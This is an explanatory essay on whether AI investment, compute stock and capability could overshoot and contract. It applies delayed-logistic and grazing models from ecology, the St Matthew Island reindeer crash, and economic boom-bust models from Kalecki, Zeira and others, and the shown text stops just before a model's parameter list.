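# Could AI Growth Overshoot and Contract Instead of Levelling Off?

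## What could rise and fall: investment, computing capacity and capability

Artificial intelligence (AI) has grown quickly since OpenAI launched ChatGPT in 2022. Each year, companies spend more on AI, own more of the computer chips it runs on, and build more capable systems. Most forecasts are about how fast this growth will continue. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), a working paper for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, sets out four scenarios, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. In the lowest, AI plateaus at about its 2025 level. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* has three scenarios, in which progress has slowed, continued or taken off. Neither publication includes a scenario in which AI rises and then falls back.

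Animal populations sometimes rise and then fall back, and ecologists have worked out when to expect it. Asking the same question about AI first requires specifying what is growing, because "AI growth" can refer to several quantities that need not move together. For example, spending on chips could halve in the same year that the best model improves.

### Models and the chips they run on

A current AI system is built around a model, a large network of simple processing units arranged in layers. Each connection between two units has a strength, recorded as a number called a weight. The weights largely determine how the model turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. A developer can store the weights as a file, copy it, and keep it secret or publish it. A model whose weights anyone can download is called an open-weight model.

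Training sets a network's weights. A developer feeds the network an enormous number of examples, and when the output is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. The first and largest round, pre-training, takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence on AI. A further round, post-training, refines the network for particular uses. In early 2026, the computing for one leading training run cost about $500 million, and projections for the next generation ranged from $1 billion to $10 billion.

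Inference is the running of a model after training. Every question from a user requires more computing, so the cost of inference rises with use, while developers pay the main cost of training once per model. Many newer models also need more computing for each answer because they generate intermediate steps, called a "chain of thought", before replying.

Both activities need AI chips. The most common kind is the graphics processing unit (GPU), which performs many calculations at once. Google's tensor processing unit (TPU) is designed more narrowly for the matrix arithmetic in AI models. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), a guide for the US Congress, defines both chips this way. Chips differ greatly in computing power, so analysts count them in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one H100, a GPU from the American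 company Nvidia.

### How spending becomes capability

AI investment passes through several steps before it produces a model. A handful of companies pay for most of the chips and for the buildings and power supply around them. This spending on long-lived assets is called capital expenditure. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Companies such as Nvidia design the chips, and contract manufacturers, above all TSMC in Taiwan, make them.

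Chips must be installed after they are sold. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts all chips sold by the end of 2025 at roughly 20 million H100-equivalents. About 16 million of these were running at that date if installation takes three months, or about 12 million if it takes six. The lead time, from the decision to build computing capacity until that capacity is in use, is longer still because it also includes ordering the chips and constructing the building that houses them.

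OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies best known for their models, rent most of their computing power from cloud companies and divide it among research, training and inference. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the five best-equipped developers together had less than half of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025. The rest probably went to smaller language models and to uses such as image generation and social media recommendations. A cut in the total could therefore affect mainly the leading developers or leave them largely unaffected.

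Developers turn computing into capability through training and, increasingly, through longer inference. They rely on scaling laws, the measured pattern that a tenfold increase in training computing tends to improve performance by a predictable amount. This pattern has held across a millionfold range of model sizes. Hobbs and colleagues report that the computing used for leading models has more than quadrupled each year since 2010, but they warn that scaling laws are trends in past data and that the gains could flatten.

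Part of the growth in AI capability comes from algorithmic progress, which is improvement in methods that yields the same capability from less computing. From 2012 to 2023, it halved the computing needed for a fixed level of performance about every eight months. Buying more chips does not by itself produce better methods, but researchers do use computing to find and test them, so it is unclear how far algorithmic progress would continue if computing stopped growing.

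### Four quantities

A flow is an amount per year, and a stock is the amount that has built up by a given moment. *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 Club of Rome study that modelled the world economy on a computer, uses factories and machines as its example. Investment adds to this stock of capital each year, depreciation (wear and scrapping) reduces it, and the stock grows only while investment exceeds depreciation.

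*Yearly investment* in AI is a flow. It consists mainly of capital expenditure, which Epoch AI expected to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026.

The *compute stock* is all AI chips in working order at a given time, measured by their computing power. New chips flow in, and failed or retired chips drop out. According to Epoch AI, the inflow, measured by the computing power of chips sold each quarter, has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. It has grown faster than spending, partly because a dollar buys roughly 30% more computing power each year.

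*Frontier capability* is what the best model yet trained can do. It behaves like a stock because successful training runs raise it and it stays the same through a year without training.

*Available capability* is what users can get at a given time, in quality, quantity and price. Its quality depends on models that developers have already trained, but its quantity is a flow, the number of answers a day that the chips in service can produce. Frontier and available capability can diverge even in a boom. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 although the model had improved in line with the scaling laws. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* reported that during 2026 developers who build on AI models were running into rate limits, which cap how much a customer can use, and that some read the limits as a sign of scarce computing. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) found that demand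 for tokens, the fragments of text that models process, appeared to be growing much faster than supply.

Price and quantity can also diverge. The hourly price of renting a GPU had risen about 30% by May 2026, yet Epoch AI reported in September that the price of AI was falling thirteenfold a year. Both can be true partly because each chip now does more. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold.

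Forecasts sometimes infer a change in one of these quantities from a change in another with little explanation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a "potential ceiling on capability progress" if AI investments fail to earn revenue and companies cut them sharply. Its version of the OECD scenarios includes a large drop in investment as one of the routes to a plateau in capability. Falling investment may well cause capability to level off, but that link needs its own argument.

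### Slower growth and contraction

A contraction is a fall in the level of a quantity. Slower growth is a rise that has become smaller, and reports of a slump often blur the two. Suppose a company starts with 200 identical chips and each year retires a tenth of the chips it had when the year began:

| Year | Chips bought | Chips retired | Chips at year's end | Change in the stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
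| 1 | 120 | 20 | 300 | +50% |
| 2 | 60 | 30 | 330 | +10% |
| 3 | 23 | 33 | 320 | −3% |

In year 2 purchases fall by half, but the stock of chips still grows, though more slowly. The stock shrinks in year 3, when the company buys fewer chips than it retires. If the company had kept buying 120 chips every year, its stock would have kept rising towards 1,200, the level at which yearly retirements, a tenth of the stock, would equal purchases. Epoch AI similarly says that flat spending could keep increasing the real industry's compute stock for years.

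### Four paths

In ecology, an environment's carrying capacity is the largest population it can sustain. The term also applies to other quantities, such as AI spending, whose carrying capacity is the level that revenue and credit can support. A growing quantity can follow four broad paths relative to its carrying capacity.

With *continued growth*, no limit takes hold during the period in question. The quantity may grow exponentially, with each year's increase proportional to the amount already there.

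On an *S-curve*, or logistic curve, a quantity grows quickly at first, then more slowly as it nears its limit, and levels off there without passing it. For this to happen, whatever slows growth must take effect while the quantity is still below the limit.

If whatever slows growth acts late, the quantity grows past the carrying capacity (overshoots) and has to come down again. In *overshoot with oscillation*, the limit stays the same, so the quantity has room to grow again after it falls, and it may pass the limit again and oscillate around it. The University of Leeds' *Delay, Overshoot And Oscillation*, a teaching page on modelling, attributes this outcome to a carrying capacity that the population does not affect, but adds that in most real cases the population does affect it.

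*Overshoot with collapse* can follow when the limit, or carrying capacity, is erodible, meaning that overuse lowers it, as when deer without predators strip the plants they feed on. The quantity then falls towards the lowered limit and does not recover soon. On the way up, and for some time after the peak, this path can look just like overshoot with oscillation. The two differ in whether the limit has been eroded by the time the quantity comes back down to it.

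### The argument in four premises

The argument that AI could overshoot and contract, and that its abilities would go down with its finances, rests on four premises:

1. *Builders learn late that they have passed a limit.* Chips and buildings ordered in good times keep arriving after conditions have changed. Fast growth makes this worse, because more goes up during the same delay.
2. *Spending is running ahead of what revenue and credit can sustain.* It has passed its carrying capacity, or will do so on its present course.
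3. *Growth damages its own support.* The boom uses up or spoils something that it needs, so that the limit comes down.
4. *When spending falls, capability falls too.* Less money means less computing, and less computing means AI that can do less.

Spending overshoots sharply only when builders spend more than their revenue can support and learn of it late. If they notice at once, they can cut orders, and spending levels off or dips slightly. If warnings come late but revenue still covers the spending, there is no excess to correct yet. Overspending can also end without a fall if revenue grows enough to cover it, as investors hope. In that case, the carrying capacity has risen to match the spending.

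Whether growth damages its own support mainly affects what happens after the peak. Spending can recover, and perhaps overshoot again, if lenders, customers and suppliers are still in place, but the contraction becomes a collapse if the boom has ruined them or driven them away. Such damage could also cause the overshoot, by lowering a limit that was once well above spending until spending exceeds it.

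None of this affects capability unless capability depends on spending. A forum essay, *The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble* (LLMs are large language models, the kind behind chatbots), defines a bubble as companies being unable to earn enough to justify what they have invested. The technology could still be useful or even transformative. In that case investors would lose a great deal of money, but the models would remain. If capability does depend on spending, frontier capability and the capability available to users may depend on it differently. A company short of money could keep the weights of its best model on a disk, leaving frontier capability unchanged, and still be unable to pay for the chips that serve the model to its users.

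## How delay and depletion make populations overshoot

Population ecology starts from an equation in which overshoot cannot happen. The mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst proposed it in 1836, and it produces the S-curve:

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

N is the population size, and dN/dt is how fast it changes. K is the carrying capacity, and r is the growth rate when the population is small and food is plentiful. At first N/K is close to zero, so the population grows almost exponentially. At half the carrying capacity, growth per animal is half of r, and at K it is zero.

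A population that starts below K can therefore never pass it, because to get past K it would have to be still growing when it arrived there. Ruan (2006), in *Delay Differential Equations in Single Species Dynamics*, gives the exact solution, which for a starting population N₀ can be written as:

N(t) = K × N₀ / (N₀ + (K − N₀)e^(−rt))

If N₀ is below K, the denominator is always larger than N₀, so N(t) stays below K even as it keeps getting closer.

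### Growth that responds late

The equation assumes that crowding slows growth at once. In 1948 the ecologist G. Evelyn Hutchinson pointed out that this is wrong for *Daphnia*, the water flea. The size of a brood depends on how much food the mother had while her eggs were forming, some time before they hatch. In the meantime other broods hatch and eat the same food. Hutchinson therefore made growth depend on the population a time T earlier:

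dN/dt = rN(t) × [1 − N(t − T)/K]

How this population behaves depends on the product rT. Lecture notes from the University of Northern British Columbia describe it as the ratio of the delay to 1/r, the time the population takes to respond. A slow-growing population can tolerate a long delay, while a fast-growing one gets into trouble with a short one. (For a company building data centres, T would include the lead time.)

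If rT is below 1/e, about 0.37, the population still rises smoothly to K. Between 0.37 and π/2, about 1.57, it can rise past K and then swing below and above it, with the swings shrinking over time. Above 1.57, the population settles into a repeating cycle.

Both thresholds come from considering small gaps between the population and K. If X is the gap, Hutchinson's equation reduces to dX/dt = −rX(t − T). In a smooth approach, the gap shrinks exponentially, as e^(−λt) for some rate λ. Substituting this into the equation gives r = λe^(−λT), which is at most 1/(eT), so no smooth approach exists once rT is above 1/e. A swing that neither fades nor grows has the form X = sin(rt), which first satisfies the equation at rT = π/2, when the delay T is a quarter of a cycle. Hutchinson stated the second threshold without proof, and Liz (2014), in *Delayed Logistic Population Models Revisited*, credits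 the proof to the mathematician N. D. Hayes.

For example, a herd with a carrying capacity of 1,000 and r = 0.5 a year grows by about 65% a year when food is plentiful. This herd has numbered 100 for some time when it starts to grow. The delay is four years, so rT = 2.

For the first four years, the growth rate depends on a herd size of 100, the population four years earlier. The rate is 0.5 × (1 − 100/1,000) = 0.45 a year, and the herd reaches about 600. It passes 1,000 shortly after year 5 but is still growing at 0.42 a year, because the herd had only about 170 animals four years earlier. Growth stops only when the population four years earlier was 1,000, shortly after year 9. By then the herd has about 2,900 animals.

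The way down works the same way. The herd is back at 1,000 in year 12, but its growth now reflects the 2,550 animals of year 8, and it is shrinking fast. It bottoms out in year 16 at about 70, fewer than it started with. With a delay of two years, or none, the same herd does much better:

| Year | No delay | Two-year delay (rT = 1) | Four-year delay (rT = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
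| 4 | 450 | 570 | 600 |
| 8 | 860 | 1,270 | 2,550 |
| 12 | 980 | 870 | 1,000 |
| 16 | 1,000 | 1,040 | 70 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 990 | 290 |
| 24 | 1,000 | 990 | 1,640 |

At year 4 the three herds are similar, and an observer could not tell from the numbers up to then which of them will crash.

The theoretical ecologist Robert May computed how large the lasting cycles are. At rT = 1.6, just above the threshold, the peak is about 2.6 times the trough. At 2.0 it is about 42 times the trough, and at 2.5 nearly 3,000 times. So a delay only a quarter longer can turn a moderate cycle into one a real herd might not survive. Below the threshold, at rT = 1, the herd in the table exceeds its limit by little more than a quarter and then dips about 13% below it.

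Slower growth or a partly immediate response makes the swings smaller, even if the delay stays the same. Liz shows that if hunters remove a constant share δ of the herd each year, the product that governs the swings falls from rT to (r − δ)T. Ruan analyses a version of the model in which growth depends on both the present and the past population. If the present population has the stronger effect, the population settles at its limit however long the delay is.

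Hutchinson's equation has had some success in reproducing the population cycles of real animals, but less in matching their actual delays. The entomologist A. J. Nicholson kept Australian sheep blowflies for nearly two years, and their numbers rose and fell every 35 to 40 days. The equation can produce a 40-day cycle, but only with a delay of about nine days, when the real delay was about 15. In 1980, Gurney and colleagues got the right delay with a model that counts new adults and deaths separately. It seems safer to rely on Hutchinson's equation for the three kinds of behaviour than for exact thresholds.

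### Living off a stock that regrows slowly

K stays fixed in both equations, however far the population exceeds it. This is reasonable for flies that get the same ration every day, but less so for grazing animals, which eat the vegetation that sets their limit. In *Are big mammals simply little mammals writ large?*, Caughley and Krebs (1983) distinguish populations that lower their own rate of increase as they become crowded from populations that only their food supply holds back. They think plant-eating mammals are unlikely to evolve such self-limitation unless their maximum rate of increase exceeds about 0.45 a year.

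For the second kind, a model has to follow the food as well as the animals. Graeme Caughley adapted the standard predator-prey equations for this in the 1970s, as Forsyth and Caley (2006), in *Testing the Irruptive Paradigm of Large-Herbivore Dynamics*, describe. A simple model of this type has two equations:

dV/dt = gV(1 − V) − aNV

dN/dt = N(cV − m)

V is the vegetation, as a share of what an ungrazed pasture would hold, and g is its regrowth rate. Each animal eats in proportion to the vegetation available, at a rate a. The herd grows by cV when it has food and shrinks at a rate m when it has none.

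Suppose c = 0.6 and m = 0.3 a year. The herd grows at 0.3 a year on a full pasture and holds steady on a half-eaten one. With slow regrowth (g = 0.05) and a = 0.00005, a half-eaten pasture can feed 500 animals indefinitely. That number is proportional to g, so a pasture that regrew ten times as fast could feed 5,000.

If 30 animals start on the ungrazed pasture, the herd passes 500 in about year 10. It is then eating roughly seven times as much as grows back each year, but 93% of the vegetation remains, and the herd is growing almost as fast as at the start. It peaks at about 2,200 in year 20, when half of the vegetation is gone. The large herd then eats the vegetation down to about 30% of its ungrazed level.

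In year 35 the herd is back at 500, the number the pasture could have fed indefinitely. But the vegetation is now too thin, so the herd is shrinking at a rate of 0.12 a year. It keeps shrinking until about year 60, when the pasture has grown back to one half and about 90 animals are left.

Neither equation contains a delay. Animal numbers still respond late because the stock of uneaten vegetation feeds the surplus animals for years before they run short of food. The population then falls below its old level because the overshoot has thinned the pasture. A thin pasture produces less new growth than a half-eaten one, so the land can support fewer animals.

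In this model the pasture eventually recovers, and so does the herd. If grazing also exposed the soil to wind and rain, g or the size of a full pasture could fall, and the herd would then approach a lower carrying capacity than before.

### The reindeer of St Matthew Island

The best-known case of this kind comes from St Matthew, a remote island of 128 square miles in the Bering Sea. David Klein, a wildlife biologist at the University of Alaska, described it in a 1968 paper that Lee (2023) reprints in *Note to File*. In August 1944 the US Coast Guard, which had a radio navigation station on the island, released 24 female and 5 male reindeer there. Its men left soon afterwards. The reindeer had no predators, and thick mats of lichen, their favourite winter food, covered much of the low ground.

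Klein counted the herd in 1957, 1963 and 1966. He also measured the plants in fixed plots on the winter range, and returned to them in 1985:

| Year | Reindeer | Reindeer per square mile | Ground covered by lichen in the plots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1944 | 29 | 0.2 | not measured |
| 1957 | 1,350 | 10.5 | 74% |
| 1963 | 6,000 | 46.9 | 13% |
| 1966 | 42 | 0.3 | not measured |
| 1985 | 0 | 0 | 31% |

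In 1957 the St Matthew reindeer were in excellent condition. Females weighed 24–53% more than those in domestic herds, and males 46–61% more. The lichen on their winter range was already damaged, and by 1963 it was almost gone. On nearby Hall Island, which reindeer never reached, the lichen mat was 8–12 cm deep, while on St Matthew's winter range it was seldom deeper than 1 cm and was mostly loose, broken pieces. The average weight of adult females had fallen 38% since 1957, and that of males 43%, to about the weight of domestic reindeer. Klein also reported that the number of fawns per 100 adult females had fallen from 75 to 60, and the number of yearlings from 45 to 26.

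Nobody was on the island during the winter that followed. Weather stations on Nunivak and St Paul, islands about 250 miles away, recorded their deepest late-winter snow in 20 years. In August 1965 a Coast Guard hunting party found about 40 live reindeer and many bleached skeletons. When Klein came back in 1966, he counted 42 animals and no young. The only male he identified had stunted antlers and was probably infertile. Klein found no fat in the marrow cavities of the dead animals' leg bones, a sign that they had starved. The size of the unborn fawns suggested that the deaths occurred in late February and March 1964.

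He gave four causes that acted together: the reindeer had overgrazed the lichen, too many of them were competing for what was left, they had entered the winter in poor condition, and deep snow covered the remaining food.

The last reindeer probably died in 1982. *Vegetation Recovery Patterns Following Overgrazing by Reindeer on St. Matthew Island*, by Klein, reported that the lichen was still far from recovered in 1985. It covered more ground than in 1963, but its living weight was less than 10% of that on Hall Island, and most of it belonged to species that reindeer like less. Studies elsewhere had estimated that recovery takes 30 to 50 years. Klein concluded that the herd had lived on growth accumulated over many years, and that each year's regrowth could replace only a fraction of it. This is close to the pasture model, with lichen as an erodible limit.

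### Overgrazing or weather?

Miller, Barry and Calvert, in *St. Matthew Island reindeer crash revisited*, dispute the second half of this account. They accept that the reindeer destroyed the lichen and that this would eventually have slowed the herd's growth. But they believe the winter alone caused the crash and would have killed nearly as many animals even if the lichen had been plentiful.

They correct the 1957 figure of 75 fawns per 100 females, which seems to come from a small sample that Klein himself had earlier rejected as biased. The full count gives about 60, the same as in 1963, so the counts no longer show a fall in births. The yearling figures for 1963 conflict, since the skeletons suggest 65 per 100 females and the live count gave 26. The herd also grew by an average of 28% a year from 1957 to 1963, close to the most that wild caribou achieve. They argue that a herd running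 out of food would first have raised fewer young and then declined over several years.

They also point to Peary caribou in the Canadian Arctic, which are the same species as reindeer. Crowding cannot explain why herds on Bathurst Island, with far less than one animal per square kilometre, lost 68%, 78% and 83% of their number in single winters of heavy snow and ice.

This makes it hard to attribute the 1964 crash directly to too many reindeer, although average growth over six years can hide a slowdown in the last one or two. Weather alone doesn't easily explain it either. The snow records come from St Paul and Nunivak, and Klein noted that the St Paul herd survived that winter well and that Nunivak lost many animals without a large die-off. Conditions on St Matthew may have been worse, for instance if rain had frozen over the food, but nobody measured them. The destruction of the lichen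 is well established and would probably have brought the herd down eventually. The winter most likely explains why it fell by 99% within months.

St Paul's first reindeer herd declined more slowly than St Matthew's. It grew from 25 animals in 1911 to 2,046 in 1938, slightly more per square kilometre than St Matthew had at its peak, and then took 12 years to shrink to eight. Overpopulation alone does not explain the decline. Gunn, Miller and Barry (2003), in *Conservation of erupting ungulate populations on islands*, point out that the herd suffered its worst proportional losses, averaging 68% a year, in the last three years, when few animals were left. They suspect snow and ice caused these losses. A much-reduced herd may therefore keep shrinking for reasons unrelated to its original excess.

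### How often herds boom and crash

For much of the twentieth century, the standard textbook example of overshoot was the deer of the Kaibab Plateau, beside the Grand Canyon in Arizona. The conservationist Aldo Leopold used their story to warn against killing wolves and cougars. In his account, the deer multiplied without predators and stripped the plateau of its food. Nautilus' *What the Deer Are Telling Us* reports that the herd peaked at 100,000 in 1924 and then crashed.

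Caughley reexamined the evidence in 1970 and found it weak. The only regular estimates came from the forest supervisor, whose figures rise from 4,000 deer in 1906 to about 30,000 in 1923, according to the reference publisher EBSCO. They stay at that level from 1924 to 1929, the years of the supposed crash. Cattle and sheep numbers on the plateau had also fallen, so the deer may have multiplied because they had more food rather than fewer predators. After this criticism, the story dropped out of most textbooks.

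The Kaibab story has since regained some support. In *Bringing back the Kaibab deer story*, Binkley, Moore and colleagues (2004) looked for evidence that did not depend on deer counts. Deer eat young aspen trees, so if there were too many deer in the 1920s, few aspens should survive from that decade. The ages of the trees and the other evidence they examined were consistent with Leopold's account, although they acknowledge that some doubt about causes remains. The aspens can show that browsing was heavy, but not whether the herd peaked at 30,000 or 100,000, or how fast it fell.

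Gunn and colleagues think the simple, dramatic Kaibab and St Matthew graphs led biologists to expect a crash after every boom. The original theory did not include a crash. Caughley based it on the tahr, a goat-like animal introduced to New Zealand, and the decline he described took nearly a decade. Klein himself listed introduced reindeer on Atka and Umnak in the Aleutians that apparently had no large die-off, and a herd on South Georgia that had levelled off at about 4,000.

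Forsyth and Caley tested this question statistically, using long series of counts from seven herds. Five had been introduced to new land, and people had largely stopped hunting or culling the other two. For each herd, they compared four models: an ordinary S-curve, a delayed logistic, a model in which the animals use up an initial surplus of food, and a model with both a surplus and a delay. For six herds, the best-fitting model was one of the three that included a delay, a surplus or both. For the seventh, the red deer on the Scottish island of Rum, an S-curve fitted about as well as a delayed logistic.

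Their estimates also give a rough idea of rT in real herds, though the thresholds apply only approximately because their model moves in yearly steps. For the red deer, rT is about 0.3, in the range where a population rises smoothly. It is about 1.1 for ibex in the Swiss National Park, which would mean fading swings, and about 2.3 for the reindeer on St Paul. For the herd on neighbouring St George, the best-fitting model had a surplus that ran out after 15 years. Forsyth and Caley add that the true carrying capacity of an island where reindeer live almost entirely on lichen may be close to zero, however large the herd temporarily becomes.

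This evidence is fair support for overshoot as a common pattern among large grazing animals on new land, but weaker support for sudden crashes. Only the ibex series met all of Forsyth and Caley's standards for data, and none of the seven studies measured the animals' food. Forsyth and Caley also warn that ecologists may be more inclined to publish on a herd that booms and crashes than on one that levels off.

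### Conditions for the four paths

Donella Meadows, Jørgen Randers and Dennis Meadows, who were among the authors of *The Limits to Growth*, generalised from cases like these in their updates of 1992 and 2004. Which path a growing population or economy takes depends, in their account, on how soon it receives a signal that it is near a limit, how fast it responds, and whether exceeding the limit damages it:

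| Path | Signal and response | The limit |
|---|---|---|
| Continued growth | No signal yet | Very far away, or itself growing |
| S-curve | Accurate signal and immediate response, or growth that stops by itself before the limit | Not exceeded |
| Overshoot with oscillation | Signal or response comes late | Does not erode, or recovers quickly |
| Overshoot with collapse | Signal or response comes late | Erodes, and recovers slowly or never |

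A delay in either the signal or the response is enough to cause overshoot. On St Matthew, the reindeer's weight provided a signal by 1963, but the herd had no quick way to respond. Mainland caribou move on when food runs short, whereas these reindeer could not leave the island and kept breeding.

Whether a limit counts as erodible depends partly on how quickly the resource recovers compared with how quickly the population grows. Grass that grows back within a season is close to a fixed limit for a herd that takes years to double. Lichen is erodible because it needs 30 to 50 years to grow back, and a herd growing by 30% a year can multiply two-hundredfold in half that time.

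## When the same mathematics describes investors

The animals in these models respond to how much food there is now, or was some time ago, and cannot work out how much there will be next year. People who invest in chips and buildings can at least try to look ahead, using order books, forecasts and the record of earlier booms. An equation that correctly predicts a crash for reindeer may therefore be wrong for companies.

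Economists have argued about this since the 1930s, because their own early models of boom and bust also relied on delay.

### Orders that arrive late

In *A Macrodynamic Theory of Business Cycles* (1935), the Polish economist Michał Kalecki started from the delay between ordering a machine or a building and receiving it. During the delay, the manufacturer's spending becomes other companies' income, and higher profits encourage more orders. Once delivered, the new equipment competes with the old for the same customers, so buying another machine looks less profitable.

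Let J be the amount by which orders exceed the replacement of worn-out equipment, and θ the lag between order and delivery. Then:

dJ/dt = (m/θ)[J(t) − J(t − θ)] − nJ(t − θ)

The first term, with strength m, is the encouragement from growing construction work. The second, with strength n, is the discouragement from equipment that companies ordered a time θ ago and are receiving now.

Kalecki put the average lag at 0.6 years, or about seven months. With m = 0.95 and n = 0.121, that is enough to make orders rise and fall in a cycle of about ten years, with a boom and a slump of about five years each. He chose the coefficients so that the cycle would neither fade nor grow. The model therefore shows how a lag could cause such a cycle, but not that a real cycle would keep going.

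Farmers provide a simpler case. A pig reaches the market roughly a year after the farmer decides to breed it. Suppose that farmers expect the current price to last, and that they breed 0.75% more pigs for every 1% by which the price exceeds its normal level. Each extra 1% of pigs lowers the price by 1.2%. If the normal price and the normal number of pigs are both 100, and something pushes the price up to 140, the market goes like this:

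| Year | Pigs sold | Price |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 140 |
| 1 | 130 | 64 |
| 2 | 73 | 132 |
| 3 | 124 | 71 |

Each swing is 0.9 times the one before, because 0.75 × 1.2 = 0.9. If this product were above 1, the swings would grow. The product has the same role as rT in Hutchinson's equation. Economists call this pattern the hog cycle, and Mordecai Ezekiel set out the general theory in *The Cobweb Theorem* (1938).

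One objection to this example is that the farmers never learn. John Muth made it precise in *Rational Expectations and the Theory of Price Movements* (1961). A farmer who understands the market knows that 130 pigs will bring a price of 64, so he doesn't breed for a price of 140. The price matches what farmers expected when they bred the pigs only if there are 100 pigs. If all farmers reason this way, the market returns to normal after a year and there is no cycle, even though pigs still take as long to grow.

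Real pig farmers seem to fall between these two extremes. Ronald Coase and Ronald Fowler, who studied British pig production in the 1930s, concluded that farmers did not simply expect current prices to last. The cycle also lasted about four years, whereas the simple theory with a one-year lag predicts two. But hog cycles continued for decades after economists published the explanation, so the farmers' foresight was evidently far from perfect. New shocks, such as changes in feed prices, may also have caused some of the later swings.

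Muth's argument also applies to Kalecki's model, since companies that read each other's order books would see the deliveries coming. But the argument assumes that people know how much the market can absorb. Pig farmers had generations of experience with this, which investors in a new technology don't have.

### A limit that nobody can see

The economist Joseph Zeira asks what happens when everyone is rational but nobody knows where the limit is in *Informational overshooting, booms, and crashes* (Zeira 1997; final version 1999). He starts with a single share whose dividend D grows at a rate a until some date and then stays constant forever. Investors know everything except the date.

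If growth stopped today, the share would be worth D/r, where r is the interest rate on a safe bond. While growth continues, it is worth more, because the dividend may still have a long way to rise. Let h be the chance per year that growth ends, given that it has not ended yet. In Zeira's model the price p then follows

dp/dt = (r + h)(p − D/r)

If h stays constant, the price is always the same multiple of D/r, and that multiple is (r + h)/(r + h − a).

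For example, with an interest rate of 5%, dividends that grow by 10% a year and a 20% yearly chance that growth ends, the multiple is 0.25/0.15, or about 1.67. A share with no growth ahead of it is worth 20 times its dividend, so this one trades at about 33 times. On the day the dividend stops growing, the price falls by 40%, even though the dividend has not fallen.

While the boom lasts, shareholders earn 3% a year in dividends and 10% from the rising price. They also face a 20% chance each year of losing 40%, which costs them 8% a year on average. Their expected return is therefore 5% a year, the same as the safe bond's, so nobody in this example has made a mistake.

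Zeira then adds production. Companies increase their capital as fast as they can, up to a limit at which further capital produces nothing. They discover the limit only when they reach it. Share prices overshoot and crash as before, but capital stops at the limit and stays there.

This result partly depends on leaving out construction time. If capacity took two years to build, everything ordered in the last two years of the boom would still arrive after the companies had found the limit. In the hog market, counting the supply already on its way is enough to prevent this, but here a company would also need to know the limit in advance.

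In a second version of the model, the unknown is how many people will start buying shares once this becomes cheaper or easier. Prices rise as long as new investors keep arriving and crash when no more come. Zeira therefore expects crashes to follow financial deregulation, and gives several examples, including Chile, which began to deregulate in 1974. Chilean share prices, adjusted for inflation, rose from 100 at the end of 1975 to 1,020 in June 1980, then fell to 400 by the start of 1983. They were still four times their 1975 level, which fits the theory better than the idea that the whole boom was a delusion.

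These cases are only illustrations. Zeira chose countries where a crash followed and does not count the deregulations after which nothing happened. He also accepts that mass psychology makes both booms and crashes larger.

In the example with a constant h, investors are no more optimistic in the tenth year of the boom than in the first. In Barbarino and Jovanovic's *Shakeouts and Market Crashes* (2007), they rationally become more optimistic if the chance that growth is about to end falls as the market gets larger. This is reasonable if most new markets come to nothing and a few become very big. Suppose that 60 of 100 new markets stop growing before they double in size. Of the remaining 40, 12 stop before they double again, and of the 28 left, only 4 stop before the next doubling. The chance of stopping falls from 60% to 30% and then to 14%, so an investor who has watched two doublings is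 right to be more confident than at the start.

The higher confidence makes the eventual fall larger. If h in the example above drops from 20% to 10% a year and stays there, the share trades at three times D/r, and its price falls by two thirds when growth ends. In Barbarino and Jovanovic's model, the crash comes when capacity outgrows demand. They fitted the model to the American telecommunications sector from 1971 to 2001, a period that ends with a crash. The fit shows that rational optimism could have produced these prices, but it doesn't rule out that investors were carried away.

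AI may meet the condition, because most new technologies stay small and AI has already grown past the size at which most of them stopped. On this reasoning, AI's growth so far is a good reason to expect more growth, and also a reason to expect a larger fall in share prices if that growth ends.

### Ships that competitors have ordered

Foresight can also fail in a familiar market if each company watches its customers more closely than it watches its competitors. *Waves in Ship Prices and Investment* (Greenwood and Hanson, 2015) studies dry bulk shipping, which carries loose cargo such as coal and grain. When ships earn a lot, owners pay high prices for used ships and order many new ones. Later returns tend to be low because the new ships compete for the same cargo.

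An owner who foresaw this would not pay much extra for a used ship in a good year, since the high earnings will soon end. But used-ship prices move far more than such short-lived changes in earnings can justify. Greenwood and Hanson explain this with two errors. Owners expect a rise in demand to last longer than it does, and they partly ignore the ships that other owners will build in response. In their 2013 working paper, Greenwood and Hanson found that their model matches the data only with both errors. Fairly modest errors are enough to cause dramatic swings in prices and investment.

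A small calculation shows the effect of partial neglect. Suppose demand has grown by 100 ships and there are ten identical owners. Each estimates what the other nine will order, then orders enough to meet the rest of the increase. If they estimate correctly, each orders 10 ships and the total is 100. If each expects the others to order only half of what they actually will, each orders about 18 and the total is 182. If each underestimates the others' orders by a tenth, the total is about 110.

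Greenwood and Hanson use a model to infer these errors from prices, orders and earnings. The case for error is strong but not conclusive, because owners who knowingly accepted lower returns in good times would produce similar data. Uncertainty about demand can matter in shipping too. Jeon (2017) relates investment cycles and overcapacity in container shipping to companies still learning how much demand to expect.

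Shipping is useful evidence because it is an old industry with good records. If shipowners still underestimate how many ships the others are building, experience alone doesn't seem to prevent this mistake. A company also has a reason to build even when it foresees a glut, since holding back would leave customers to its competitors.

### A model of supply, demand and investment

The mathematical model that comes closest to applying population ecology to AI is by Sabin Roman and Francesco Bertolotti. Roman and Bertolotti (2026), in *Toward a new AI winter?*, ask when a technology market grows steadily and when it booms and crashes. An AI winter is a period in which funding for AI and interest in it fall sharply, as happened in the 1980s. The model of a single product has three equations:

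dx/dt = bz − dx

dy/dt = ry(1 − y/u₀) − α₁xy

dz/dt = α₂xy − cz

Here x is supply, y is demand and z is investment. The terms have these meanings, with the values that Roman and Bertolotti use as their baseline:

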